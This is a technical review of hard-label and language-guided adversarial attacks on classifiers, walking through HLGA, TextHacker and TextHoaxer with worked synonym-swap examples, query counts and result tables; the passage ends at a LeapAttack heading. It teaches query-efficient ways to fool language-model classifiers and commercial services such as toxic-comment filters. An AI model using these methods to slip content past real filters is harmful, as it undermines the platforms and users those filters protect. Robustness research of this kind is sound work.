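# Hard-Label and Language-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Text and Image Classifiers

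## What the attacker sees and what the attack must achieve

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews or kinds of animal for photographs. An adversarial example is an input altered or constructed so that the classifier gives the wrong category while a person would still give the right one. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. Most people who publish attacks are testing a model's robustness, but they use security terms, calling the model the *victim model* and the tester the *attacker*.

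In a *hard-label* attack, the attacker sees only the category the victim model assigns. In a *language-guided* attack on images, the attacker makes a change that can be described in words, such as adding fog or changing a pose, rather than adding a faint pattern of noise as older image attacks do.

A small change to an input can be enough to change a classifier's label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) reports that BERT, a language model that researchers often train further as a classifier, labels the short film review "Highly watchable stuff" positive and "Exceedingly watchable stuff" negative. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how an object-recognition network such as VGG-19 can recognise a tiger cat in a photograph and then, after a slight change to the pixel values,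 label the same photograph a bus.

An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice. Words are discrete, so every change to a text is visible, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning. A text attack therefore needs replacement words that mean much the same as the originals.

### Levels of access

An attacker with full access to the victim model can compute the *gradient*, the rate at which the model's error changes with each number in the input. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the attacker knows which way to change each one. In a comparison by Brendel and colleagues, the gradient-based attack DeepFool needed an average of about 7 forward and 37 backward passes over 20 images to find an adversarial image for the network ResNet-50.

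An attacker who sees class probabilities but no gradient can still measure progress. On images, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by making small changes and measuring how the probabilities shift. On text, a common method is to delete each word in turn, note how much the probabilities shift, and then replace words in order of importance until the label changes. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, works this way (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *HQA-Attack*, 2024).

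A third option is to build a *surrogate model*, which the attacker owns and can take gradients from, and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the victim model. Researchers call this *transfer*. This approach usually requires data similar to the victim's training data, and it is unreliable. Maheshwary and colleagues altered film reviews to fool BERT and then gave them to a convolutional network, which still labelled 85.0% correctly, compared with 89.2% of the unaltered reviews. Altered sentence pairs from an entailment task transferred far better, reducing another model's accuracy from 86.0% to 53.0%.

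In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Each *query* sends one input to the victim model and returns one label, which in a two-class task is one bit of information. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the label-only attack of Brendel and colleagues used 1.2 million forward passes, though far fewer are enough if the change only has to be invisible to people. Its final images were about as close to the originals as those of the best gradient-based attacks, so the missing information mainly increased the number of queries.

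How often real attackers face this setting is less clear than the papers suggest. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real-world interfaces provide no confidence scores. Saxena (2020) acknowledges in *TextDecepter* that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft do provide them, but bases the case for this setting on products built around such classifiers, such as a social media platform that filters toxic comments and shows users only its decision. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai image services and Saxena attacked Google's text service, using only the labels even though both companies also supplied scores. These trials show what an attacker could do with labels alone, but provide little evidence of how many services return only labels.

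The hard-label setting is also useful for testing defences, whether or not it is realistic. Some defences only spoil the gradient, which makes a model look robust to every attack that needs one. An attack that uses only labels doesn't need the gradient, so it can show that the model is still vulnerable.

### The formal problem

Write the original text as x = [w₁, …, wₙ] and the victim model as f, with f(x) the correct label. Each word wᵢ has a *synonym set* S(wᵢ), which holds the permitted replacements and wᵢ itself, and the attacker builds a new text x′ by choosing one word from each set. In the formulation of Liu and colleagues, the best adversarial text is

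x* = arg max Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Sim is an automated score of how close two texts are in meaning, and the constraint on the right is the *adversarial condition*. Saxena instead requires only that Sim(x, x′) reach a minimum value, so the search can stop at the first adversarial text that reaches it. When Sim is maximised, the search continues after the first adversarial text to find one closer in meaning to the original. Guo and colleagues add fluency to the quantity that the attacker maximises and limit the number of queries to η.

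The attacker must change the label while keeping the text similar to the original. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The original text is perfectly similar to itself, and rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion will usually change its label. Meeting both requires searching a very large set of texts. If the attacker can keep each of ten words in a short review or replace it with one of 50 synonyms, there are 51¹⁰ possible texts, or roughly 10¹⁷.

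This search is hard because the label is a step function of the text. Suppose that replacing one word lowers the victim model's probability for "positive" from 0.97 to 0.70. A score-based attacker sees the drop and learns that the word matters, but a hard-label attacker sees only that the label is still "positive" and can't tell whether the replacement had any effect. Maheshwary and colleagues make this difficulty explicit in their objective, which adds 0 to the similarity if the label has changed and minus infinity if it has not. The objective therefore jumps at the *decision boundary*, the border between inputs that the victim model labels differently. Every candidate on the original text's side of the boundary scores minus infinity, so the attacker can't use the objective to rank them.

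Once the label has flipped, the objective is the similarity to the original, which varies from one text to the next and so gives the attacker something to measure. This is why most hard-label attacks start with a crude change, large enough to flip the label, and then work back towards the original while checking that the label stays flipped. Brendel and colleagues remark that starting large and shrinking the change reverses the logic of nearly all earlier attacks.

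The attacker can compute similarity on a private machine as often as needed, but each check of the adversarial condition requires a query to the victim model. A sensible attack therefore ranks candidates by similarity before querying the model. Suppose a misclassified text differs from the original in ten words, and the attacker wants to restore one original word. The attacker scores all ten possible texts for similarity, then submits them from most to least similar until one still gets the wrong label. If the first one does, the step takes ten similarity computations and one query.

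Liu and colleagues calculate that a full round of restoring original words in a text with n changed words takes about n queries if the top candidate succeeds every time, and n(n+1)/2 if only the last one does. In the example, where n is 10, these counts are 10 and 55. Other steps of their attack, such as choosing the order in which to revisit changed words, need no queries.

### Word vectors, encoders and image generators

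To compute similarity, the attacker has to turn language into numbers. A *word vector* is a list of numbers that represents a word, fitted so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike they are. Ordinary word vectors place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in much the same sentences. *Counter-fitted word vectors* correct for this by moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Maheshwary and colleagues take the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted space as the synonym set and discard those with a different part of speech. Liu and colleagues also draw 50 synonyms from these vectors. Nearby words are still not always synonyms. For example, one published attack on BERT replaces "computer" with "machinery" in a question about antivirus software.

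A *sentence encoder* represents a whole text as a vector, just as a word embedding represents a word. The usual choice is the Universal Sentence Encoder, and Sim(x, x′) is then the cosine between the vectors of the two texts. In the rest of the literature, "semantic similarity" nearly always means this score, not a person's judgment that two texts mean the same thing.

Language-guided image attacks need a way to turn words into images, such as a text-to-image model, which produces an image from a written description called the *prompt*. Many of these models are *diffusion models*. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey, gives the standard account of how they work. A forward process gradually corrupts data with noise, and the model learns to reverse it. The model then generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Latent* diffusion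 models do this on a compressed representation of the image instead of on its pixels. Attackers can interfere in two main ways. They can add a term from a classifier's gradient at each denoising step to steer the image as it forms, a technique called *guidance*. Or they can run the process backwards from an existing photograph to a noisy representation of it, alter that representation, and generate an edited version of the photograph. Both the guidance term and the usual way of choosing the alteration require gradients, so a hard-label attacker needs a surrogate model or some other search method.

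The CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million captioned images so that an image and a fitting description get similar vectors. Attackers use the cosine similarity between these vectors to check that an altered picture of a cat still matches "a photo of a cat".

### Tasks and measures

The text tasks are few, and papers reuse them. The seven datasets in the experiments of Maheshwary and colleagues are typical.

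| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 2 | 20 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a whole film review | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of a customer review | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 43 |
| Yahoo Answers | Topic of a question with its top answer | 10 | 150 |
| SNLI | Entailment between two sentences | 3 | 8 |
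| MultiNLI | Entailment, several genres of text | 3 | 10 |

In an *entailment* task, the classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The task is tricky to attack because a small edit can change the correct answer. In one published example, larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away according to the premise. The attack changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis, and BERT's answer changes from entailment to neutral. A careful reader might well agree that neutral is now correct, in which case the attack has not caused an error.

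The standard victim models for text are BERT and two smaller networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM. Guo and colleagues also attack LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, neither of which is recent as of 2026. The standard image dataset is ImageNet, which has over 14 million labelled photographs. Some language-guided work uses Animals-10, which has about 28,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker meets the adversarial condition within the stated limits. *OASIS* (2026) uses a strict version. It skips inputs that the victim model already gets wrong, and accepts an altered text only if the label flips within the query budget, few enough words change, and similarity stays high enough. Other definitions are looser. Saxena defines the rate as the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, but the reported figures divide that difference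 by the original accuracy. On MR, for example, WordCNN's accuracy falls from 78% to 18.9%, a difference of 59.1 points, and the reported success rate is 75.8%. Readers who compare success rates across papers need to check how each was calculated.

Attacks that share a starting procedure may have the same success rate. When Liu and colleagues gave four methods the same random first step, each one reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1.0%. The methods differed in the quality of their altered texts, which the field measures by semantic similarity and by the *perturbation rate*, the share of words that the attacker replaced. Changing "strange and beautiful film" to "strange and resplendent film", which flips the label from Google's service, is a perturbation rate of 25%. Maheshwary and colleagues discard any result above that rate. In an IMDB review of average length, replacing one word is a perturbation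 rate of less than 0.5%.

The *query budget* is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one input. Guo and colleagues give two reasons for a limit: queries cost money, and many near-identical inputs may expose the attacker. Academic comparisons often allow 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 350 when they attacked the paid services of Google and Alibaba, and they tested only 100 reviews there.

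### Attacks without an original picture

All of this assumes an original input to stay close to, which language-guided image attacks often don't have. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a text-to-image model generate pictures of an animal from a prompt alone, and search for prompt wordings that produce pictures the classifier gets wrong.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives definitions that fit this case. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for image x, and o(x) the label people would give it. A *perturbation-based* adversarial example is an image x within a small distance ε of some test image x₀, where f(x₀) = o(x₀) = o(x) but f(x) ≠ o(x). An *unrestricted* adversarial example is any image that people can label for which f(x) ≠ o(x), so every perturbation-based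 example is also unrestricted. In the paper's example, an attacker limited to small changes puts stickers on an existing stop sign, while an unrestricted attacker makes a new one, in another size or typeface, that drivers still recognize.

Without a distance limit, the attacker needs another way to establish the correct label of each image. A small perturbation is assumed to leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can reuse the one the test set records for the original image. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) identifies the loss of those labels as the central difficulty of unrestricted examples. Song and colleagues dealt with it by asking five paid workers to label each generated image and taking the majority vote. The two papers also define the permitted images differently. Song and colleagues require images that look realistic to people, while the 2019 paper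 allows any recognisable image. The label also has to be justified when the attacker edits an existing photograph without a distance limit. Adding fog, for example, alters almost every pixel, so a limit on pixel distance would exclude it, and the attacker has to argue instead that the correct label has not changed.

Success rates also mean something different for generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of misclassified pictures by the number generated. With plain prompts and no attack, the classifier ResNet101 already got 4.1% of the pictures wrong on average, and 29.2% of the dogs. A text study that followed the strict rule would have removed such cases beforehand. Similarity checks are also no longer free, because CLIP can score a picture only after it has been generated, and commercial generators charge for pictures or limit their number.

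### Early history

The early label-only attacks, from 2004 onwards, applied only to linear classifiers and a few other simple kinds. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on labels collected from the victim model, an approach that worked on handwritten digits but had not yet been shown to work on varied photographs. Brendel and colleagues then introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only method for deep networks on ImageNet. It starts from random noise that the network labels differently from the original image, then takes small random steps along the decision boundary and towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Later work on images has largely aimed to reduce the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries on six ImageNet classifiers, outperforming four earlier label-only attacks.

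Hard-label attacks on text followed in 2020, though which came first is arguable. Maheshwary and colleagues wrote in December that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to explore the hard-label setting for language, and Liu and colleagues later credited them with the first such attack. Saxena had made the same claim in August. Both claims need qualifying, because Maheshwary and colleagues cite a 2017 label-only attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh, which relied on a generative network and needed training data.

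The two 2020 attacks handle the step function differently. Saxena stays on the original side of the boundary and gets extra information from the labels by submitting parts of a review. A synonym that fails to flip the whole text may still flip its own sentence, and Saxena counts that as progress. BERT kept 30.9% accuracy on IMDB when the attack used combinations of sentences as a guide, and 63.2% when it did not. Maheshwary and colleagues first cross the boundary with random synonyms, then improve the text by evolutionary search. They report 99.8% success against WordLSTM on IMDB with 2.9% of words changed, while Saxena reached 64.0% with 2.8%.

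## Finding a first misclassified text and improving it by evolutionary search

The 2020 attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which later papers call HLGA or HLBB, has three stages. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, then restores original words while keeping the label wrong. Finally, it runs a *genetic algorithm*, a search that keeps several candidate texts at once and creates new ones from the better candidates. The 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues still starts with the same kind of random replacement.

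### From a random start to three changed words

Take this 20-word film review, which is invented, as are the labels and similarity scores that follow:

> A charming and often funny drama, with strong acting from its young cast and a clever, moving story about grief.

A sentiment classifier labels the example text positive. The attacker prepares a set of up to 50 synonyms for each word, ignoring function words such as "and", then picks 30% of the positions at random, which is six in this text. At each position, the attacker replaces the original word with a random synonym and queries the classifier. This stage ends when the label flips or the attacker has tried all six positions. If the label is still correct, the attack has failed, because the later stages need a misclassified text to work on.

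Suppose the six positions hold "story", "strong", "charming", "young", "clever" and "funny", in that order, and the label turns negative only at the sixth replacement:

> A quaint and often comical drama, with forceful acting from its youthful cast and a cunning, moving tale about grief.

The perturbation rate is 30% and the similarity to the original is 0.72.

Next the attacker restores each original word on its own, leaving the other five replacements in place, and queries the result. Restoring "charming" or "funny" makes the label positive again, so those replacements stay for now. Restoring any of the other four leaves the label negative, and the attacker ranks them by the similarity of the resulting text: 0.77 for "clever", 0.76 for "strong", 0.75 for "young" and 0.74 for "story". The attacker then restores them cumulatively in that order, with a query each time, and stops at the first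 one that turns the label positive. Here "clever", "strong" and "young" go back safely, but "story" does not. Three changed words remain, and the similarity is now 0.83:

> A quaint and often comical drama, with strong acting from its young cast and a clever, moving tale about grief.

The stopping rule is crude, because if "strong" had failed, the attacker would have stopped without trying "young" or "story". Liu and colleagues also object to fixing the order in advance, because each restored word changes how much the next would add to the similarity. Their own attack ranks the words again after every restoration.

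These two stages take few queries. With six positions, the attacker makes at most six queries while replacing words, six while restoring them individually and five while restoring them cumulatively, or 17 in all. The cumulative round never includes the last word replaced, because that replacement flipped the label and undoing it alone gives back a text that the victim model has already classified correctly. The example took 16 queries.

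This count depends on the 30% cap, which later experiments seem not to have enforced. Liu and colleagues write that the random start continues until the label flips, and the starts they measured on five datasets changed between 31% and 43% of the words. For short film reviews the figure was 39%, or about eight words in a text of 20, which would raise the simple bound from 18 queries to 24.

### The genetic search

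A genetic algorithm needs a *fitness* score to decide which candidates are better. Alzantot and colleagues (2018) had already attacked text classifiers with a genetic algorithm that based this score on the victim model's class probabilities. Maheshwary and colleagues instead base it on similarity to the original text, and use the victim model's labels only to reject texts that no longer fool it.

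The basic operation is *mutation*, in which the attacker tries to improve the text at one changed position. The attacker first puts the original word back and keeps it if the label stays wrong. Otherwise, the attacker tries every synonym of the original word, discards the texts that the victim model classifies correctly, and keeps the remaining text most similar to the original, provided it is at least as similar as before. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms.

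Mutating each changed position once gives the first population. In the example there are three positions, so this step costs up to 3 × 51 = 153 queries, far more than everything before it. Suppose it yields these three candidates:

| Position | Replacement before | Replacement after | Similarity of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | "quaint" | "cute" | 0.85 |
| "funny" | "comical" | "humorous" | 0.86 |
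| "story" | "tale" | "narrative" | 0.84 |

Each candidate has one new word and keeps the old replacements in the other two positions. In *selection*, the attacker draws two parents at random, where a candidate with similarity z is chosen with probability proportional to eᶻ. The similarities are close together, so the draw is nearly even. The candidate at 0.86 is only about 2% more likely to be picked than the one at 0.84.

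*Crossover* then builds a child by choosing each word at random from one parent or the other. If the parents are the first two candidates, one possible child has both "cute" and "humorous", with "tale" still in place of "story". Suppose its label is negative and its similarity 0.88. The attacker makes 29 children this way, discards those that fail the adversarial condition or score below the best text found so far, and mutates each survivor at one randomly chosen position. In this child, suppose that position is "story". Putting the original word back failed earlier, but with "cute" and "humorous" in the text the label now stays negative:

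> A cute and often humorous drama, with strong acting from its young cast and a clever, moving story about grief.

Two of the 20 words have changed, a perturbation rate of 10%, and the similarity is 0.92. The best text always passes into the next generation, so the result can't get worse. The search runs for at most 100 generations and mutates each position at most 25 times.

A single later generation could take up to 1,508 queries: 29 to check the children and 29 × 51 to mutate all of them. If the limit of 25 mutations per position applies to the whole run, three positions allow at most 75 mutations, or 3,825 queries. Checking children over 100 generations adds up to 2,900, so the maximum for this short review is about 6,700 queries.

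A careful attacker would use far fewer queries. The part-of-speech filter often leaves fewer than 50 synonyms, and many queries are repeats. For example, two parents that differ in two positions can produce only four distinct children, however many times the attacker crosses them. Mutation also wastes queries, because the published algorithm queries every synonym before comparing similarities. Ranking the synonyms by similarity first would find the same word with fewer queries.

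Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many queries their attack used. Maheshwary (2023) later wrote in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep learning Models for NLP* that attacks based on combinatorial optimisation are extremely slow and need a massive number of queries. This criticism was aimed at score-based attacks, but it applies to HLGA too.

### How a poor start traps the search

The genetic search only works on positions that were still changed when it began. Suppose replacing "moving" with "stirring" would have flipped the example review's label by itself. The random draw did not include "moving", so mutation and crossover cannot find that one-word attack, and the search ends with two changed words. If all 20 positions are eligible, a draw of six includes any particular word 30% of the time and any particular pair only about 8% of the time.

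The restoring stage narrows the choice further by excluding every position it restores from the later search. It also always keeps the last replacement made, whether or not that word was a good one to change. In the example this was "funny", which entered the final text because it came sixth in a random list. Guo and colleagues point out that each such decision removes combinations of positions from the search, including some that would have worked. Their own attack still has this problem to some extent, since it too draws only on positions changed at the start. They argue that a search over every word would be too large to cover.

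The search over the remaining positions can still get stuck at a *local optimum*, a text that no single permitted change improves even though a better text exists. Mutation accepts a new synonym only if it leaves the text at least as similar to the original as before, so it can't pass through a worse text to reach a better one. Crossover can change several words at once, but only by recombining words already in the parent texts.

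Maheshwary and colleagues argue that the narrowing improves the search on average, and their tests on BERT support this. Without the restoring stage, the genetic algorithm ran at least five times slower and usually ended at a local optimum. The table gives the share of words changed, with similarity in brackets.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% (0.60) | 24.3% (0.57) | 34.6% (0.22) |
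| Start and restoring | 6.0% (0.80) | 9.7% (0.74) | 21.0% (0.26) |
| Start and genetic search | 4.2% (0.81) | 7.2% (0.74) | 18.0% (0.37) |
| All three | 3.1% (0.89) | 6.7% (0.80) | 16.7% (0.45) |

Restoring original words produces most of the gain in similarity on the long IMDB and Yelp reviews, and takes few queries. SNLI's texts are much shorter, so they have fewer words to restore, and most of the gain comes from finding better synonyms.

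None of this measures how often a bad start keeps the attacker from finding a much better text. Most comparisons between attacks can't measure it either, because all the methods begin from the same random start. An experimenter would have to attack each text several times from different starts and compare the best result with the typical one.

### What HLGA achieved

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The victim models were BERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM for classification, and BERT, ESIM and InferSent for entailment. They mainly compared their attack with TextFooler, which uses class probabilities. The last column of the table comes from Liu and colleagues, who later ran HLGA against BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries per text.

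| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before | After TextFooler | After HLGA | Words HLGA changed | Words changed at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| IMDB | 90.0% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Yelp | 96.5% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 79.1% | 18.2% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

HLGA usually reduced accuracy more than TextFooler and usually changed fewer words, which is surprising because it sees only labels, while TextFooler uses probabilities. TextFooler did better in a few cases, such as BERT on SNLI, where it left 4.0% accuracy and HLGA left 5.2%. The most likely explanation for HLGA's advantage is that it searches longer. TextFooler makes a single pass through the words and stops when the label changes, while HLGA may go on improving a text for 100 generations. The comparison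 shows that labels alone are enough to find good adversarial texts, but without query counts for either attack, it can't show that they are as efficient as probabilities.

The 1,000-query column supports this reading, since HLGA changed between 36% and 78% more words under that limit than its inventors had reported. Some of the gap may arise because the papers average over different texts, but a search that can use thousands of queries would be expected to do worse with only 1,000. Ye, Miao and colleagues had already argued in *TextHoaxer* (2022) that keeping a population of candidates leads to poor texts when queries are scarce.

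Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to classify a quarter of the adversarial texts from IMDB and SNLI without seeing the correct labels. The evaluators gave 96% of the IMDB texts and 92% of the SNLI texts the same label as the original. They rated grammar at 4.44 and 4.13 out of 5, and similarity in meaning at 0.93 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later studies of HLGA reported lower figures. Liu and colleagues had ten volunteers classify 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, and the volunteers were right on 84.4% for IMDB and 82.6% for MR. Part of the drop from 96% could be due to the extra words changed under a query limit. People also disagree about unaltered reviews, so without the volunteers' accuracy on the originals, it is hard to tell how many errors the attack caused.

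### Learning from labels that flip back

HLGA uses each label to accept or reject one text, then discards it. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the labels and uses them to estimate which words matter. The attacker learns little about this from labels while the victim model still classifies the text correctly, but a misclassified text is much less stable. Changing one of its words to another synonym often restores the correct label, which tells the attacker that the replaced word was helping to fool the model.

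TextHacker starts more drastically than HLGA, replacing words at random throughout the text until the label flips. The attacker then sets up a *weight table* with a row for each word of the original text and a column for each word permitted in that position. Yu and colleagues allow four synonyms plus the original word, so a 20-word review has a table of 20 × 5 numbers, all initially zero. Each entry is an estimate of how useful its word is to the attack, and the sum of a row is an estimate of how much that position matters.

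The attacker updates the table after each step of *local search*, which changes up to five of the replaced words at once, either to their originals or to other synonyms. Suppose that in the invented review the attacker changes "quaint" to "cute". With the reward of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues use, the weights move as follows:

| Label after the change | "cute" | "quaint" | Total for the position |
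|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct again | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

If the label is still wrong, the weight of "cute" rises because the word has proved usable. The position itself matters less than before, because the attacker could change the word there without losing the misclassification. The old word therefore loses twice as much weight as "cute" gains, which lowers the position's total. If the label becomes correct, the weight changes reverse sign and the attacker returns to the previous text.

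The attacker then uses the table to pick a position to revisit, with probability proportional to 1 − σ(W), where W is the position's row total and σ(W) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵂ). A position with a total of −0.5, which seemed unimportant, is about 1.6 times as likely to be picked as one with a total of +0.5 (0.62 against 0.38). Over many steps, the attacker restores original words where this does not harm the attack and tends to keep the substitutes that maintain the wrong label. When choosing among synonyms, the attacker favours those with high weights.

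The learning is imprecise because, if five words change at once and the label becomes correct, all five positions gain importance, even though only one may have been responsible. Later steps have to correct this by trying other combinations of words. Yu and colleagues compared the finished table with importance scores computed from BERT's probabilities for a few chosen texts. The two agreed on the most important words, but so few examples are weak evidence that they agree in general.

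Local search alone would get stuck in local optima, so TextHacker also uses *recombination*, which mixes two texts word by word as HLGA's crossover does, except that the weights influence which parent supplies each word. The population is four texts. In each generation, the attacker adds two recombined texts, gives all six eight steps of local search, and keeps the best four. This takes about 48 queries, fewer than a single HLGA mutation may need with 50 synonyms. Fitness is the share of words left unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to run a sentence encoder.

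### TextHacker against HLGA

Yu and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset, averaged over five runs. They allowed 2,000 queries for classification and counted a success only if the attack changed fewer than 25% of the words. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | HLGA success | TextHacker success | Words HLGA changed | Words TextHacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
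| MR | 65.8% | 73.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| IMDB | 77.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Yelp | 57.1% | 63.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| AG News | 54.7% | 63.2% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 82.0% | 87.2% | 7.7% | 6.3% |

Results on WordCNN and WordLSTM followed the same pattern. TextHacker had a larger lead on entailment with 500 queries, scoring 70.3% versus 57.2% on SNLI, though it changed slightly more words (15.0% versus 14.0%).

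HLGA's 77.0% on IMDB is far below the 98.9% that Maheshwary and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. The small number of synonyms may explain the gap. Yu and colleagues gave the attacker only four per word, so many texts may have no adversarial version within the 25% limit, or none that a random start is likely to reach. The query limit is probably not the main reason, since Liu and colleagues brought BERT's accuracy on IMDB down to 0.1% with the random start, 50 synonyms per word and only 1,000 queries.

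Two score-based attacks did worse on IMDB in the same test. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 50.9% of the reviews, and a particle swarm attack by Zang and colleagues (2020) on 60.3%. Both start on the original text's side of the decision boundary and can use up their queries before crossing it. The genetic attack's success rate depended heavily on population size. It was 35.5% with a population of 30 and 88.2% with a population of four. The latter rate was higher than TextHacker's, but the attack changed 9.4% of the words.

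Yu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of TextHacker to see what each contributed on IMDB. Without the weight table, success fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the share of words changed rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. The table therefore mainly reduces the number of words changed once the label has flipped. Replacing local search with HLGA's mutation raised the share almost as much, to 6.1%. Replacing recombination with HLGA's crossover raised it only to 3.7%, so most of the improvement comes from how TextHacker chooses single changes.

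TextHacker scores slightly lower than HLGA on encoder-measured similarity, at 82.3% against 84.9% on IMDB. This is expected, since HLGA searches for high encoder scores and TextHacker ignores them. Human readers, however, favored TextHacker. Twenty volunteers read altered versions of 20 MR reviews and gave 84.5% of TextHacker's texts the original label, compared with 79.0% of HLGA's. They also judged TextHacker's texts closer in meaning to the originals, at 1.9 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very different). With only 20 reviews, a gap of about 5.5 points could arise if every volunteer changed their label for a single review. In an equally small trial on Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker succeeded on 75% of 20 reviews and HLGA on 65%, a difference of two reviews. TextHacker took 5.7 minutes per attack and HLGA took 8.7.

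Neither attack removes every bad entry from the synonym sets. In one MR review that praises two lead performances, HLGA changed eight words and TextHacker changed three. HLGA replaced "heroine" with "smack", presumably because the word vector for "heroine" is close to those of words for the drug heroin. Both words are nouns, so the part-of-speech filter allows the replacement.

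## Choosing replacement words by directions between word vectors

HLGA and TextHacker treat a synonym set as a list of unrelated words, so an attacker who tests "quaint" as a replacement for "charming" learns nothing about "cute". Word vectors can relate these words by giving a direction from one to another. If changing "quaint" to "cute" brings a text closer to the original, another word in the same direction may bring it closer still. Several attacks published since 2022 use this idea to find good replacements with fewer queries.

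### Turning words into points and back

Some label-only attacks on images search by direction. HopSkipJumpAttack moves a misclassified picture to the decision boundary, tests small random changes there, and uses the resulting labels to estimate a gradient. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why this doesn't carry over to text. First, an image attacker reaches the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the original and a misclassified picture, but no text lies halfway between two words. Second, a text attacker can test only permitted words, rather than changes in any direction as with images. Third, adding a gradient to a word vector usually gives a point that matches no word, a problem that doesn't arise with pictures.

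To get around this, the attacker represents each replacement by a *difference vector*, the vector of the new word minus the vector of the original. An unchanged word has a difference vector of zero. The difference vectors for a text of n words form a *perturbation matrix* with n rows, and the attacker can adjust its entries by any amount. But the attacker has to round each row to a real word before querying the victim model.

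In an invented two-dimensional example, "charming" is at (0, 0), "cute" at (0.6, 0.2) and "delightful" at (0.2, 0.7). If the search reaches (0.5, 0.5), the nearest word is "cute", at a distance of 0.32, followed by "delightful" at 0.36. Moving 0.11 to (0.4, 0.55) changes the word to "delightful", but moving 0.21 to (0.55, 0.3) leaves it as "cute".

Rounding removes the smoothness that made the continuous space attractive, because similarity and label stay constant across all points that round to the same word and then jump at the edge of that region. The rounded word may fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary even when the unrounded point looked promising, and the attacker has to query the model to find out.

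### TextHoaxer: optimising the whole matrix

*TextHoaxer* begins with HLGA's random start and then adjusts the perturbation matrix P to minimise

L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here pᵢ is the difference vector for word i and γᵢ is its magnitude. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts. The second (pairwise) term penalises each replacement that is far from the original word. The third (sparsity) term pushes magnitudes towards zero, because a short enough vector rounds back to the original word. The published weights are 1 for similarity and 0.1 for each of the other two.

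The attacker can't differentiate the similarity term through the rounding step, so TextHoaxer estimates the term's slope by trial. At each step the attacker draws a matrix U of random numbers and forms a trial matrix P + 0.5U. To turn the trial matrix into text, the attacker puts replacements into the original one at a time, starting with the longest vectors, until the label flips. If the trial text is more similar to the original than the current text is, the attacker moves P towards U, and otherwise moves it away.

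Suppose the current text scores 0.83 and the trial text scores 0.87. The gain is 0.04, which becomes 0.08 when divided by 0.5. The attacker multiplies this by the published step size of 0.3 and adds 0.024U to P. The pairwise term also shrinks every row by 6% at each step, regardless of the trial's result.

This estimate is noisy because one similarity score adjusts every row. If a better word for "charming" caused the gain, the estimate also favors the random change at "story". Ye and colleagues also object that random directions may round to only some of the available synonyms, so the search never considers the rest. One advantage of the noise is that it reaches every row, as the formula is written, so TextHoaxer can change words that the random start left alone, which HLGA can't do.

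With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on MR, TextHoaxer reached 67.3% similarity and changed 11.9% of words, compared with 62.5% and 14.5% for HLGA. On IMDB, its similarity was only 1.5 points higher than HLGA's. *TextHoaxer* also reports a trial in which people ranked six altered versions of each of 20 texts by closeness to the original. TextHoaxer and HLGA tied for first, with an average rank of 3.39, so the readers didn't notice the improvement the encoder measured.

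### LeapAttack: testing real words near the boundary

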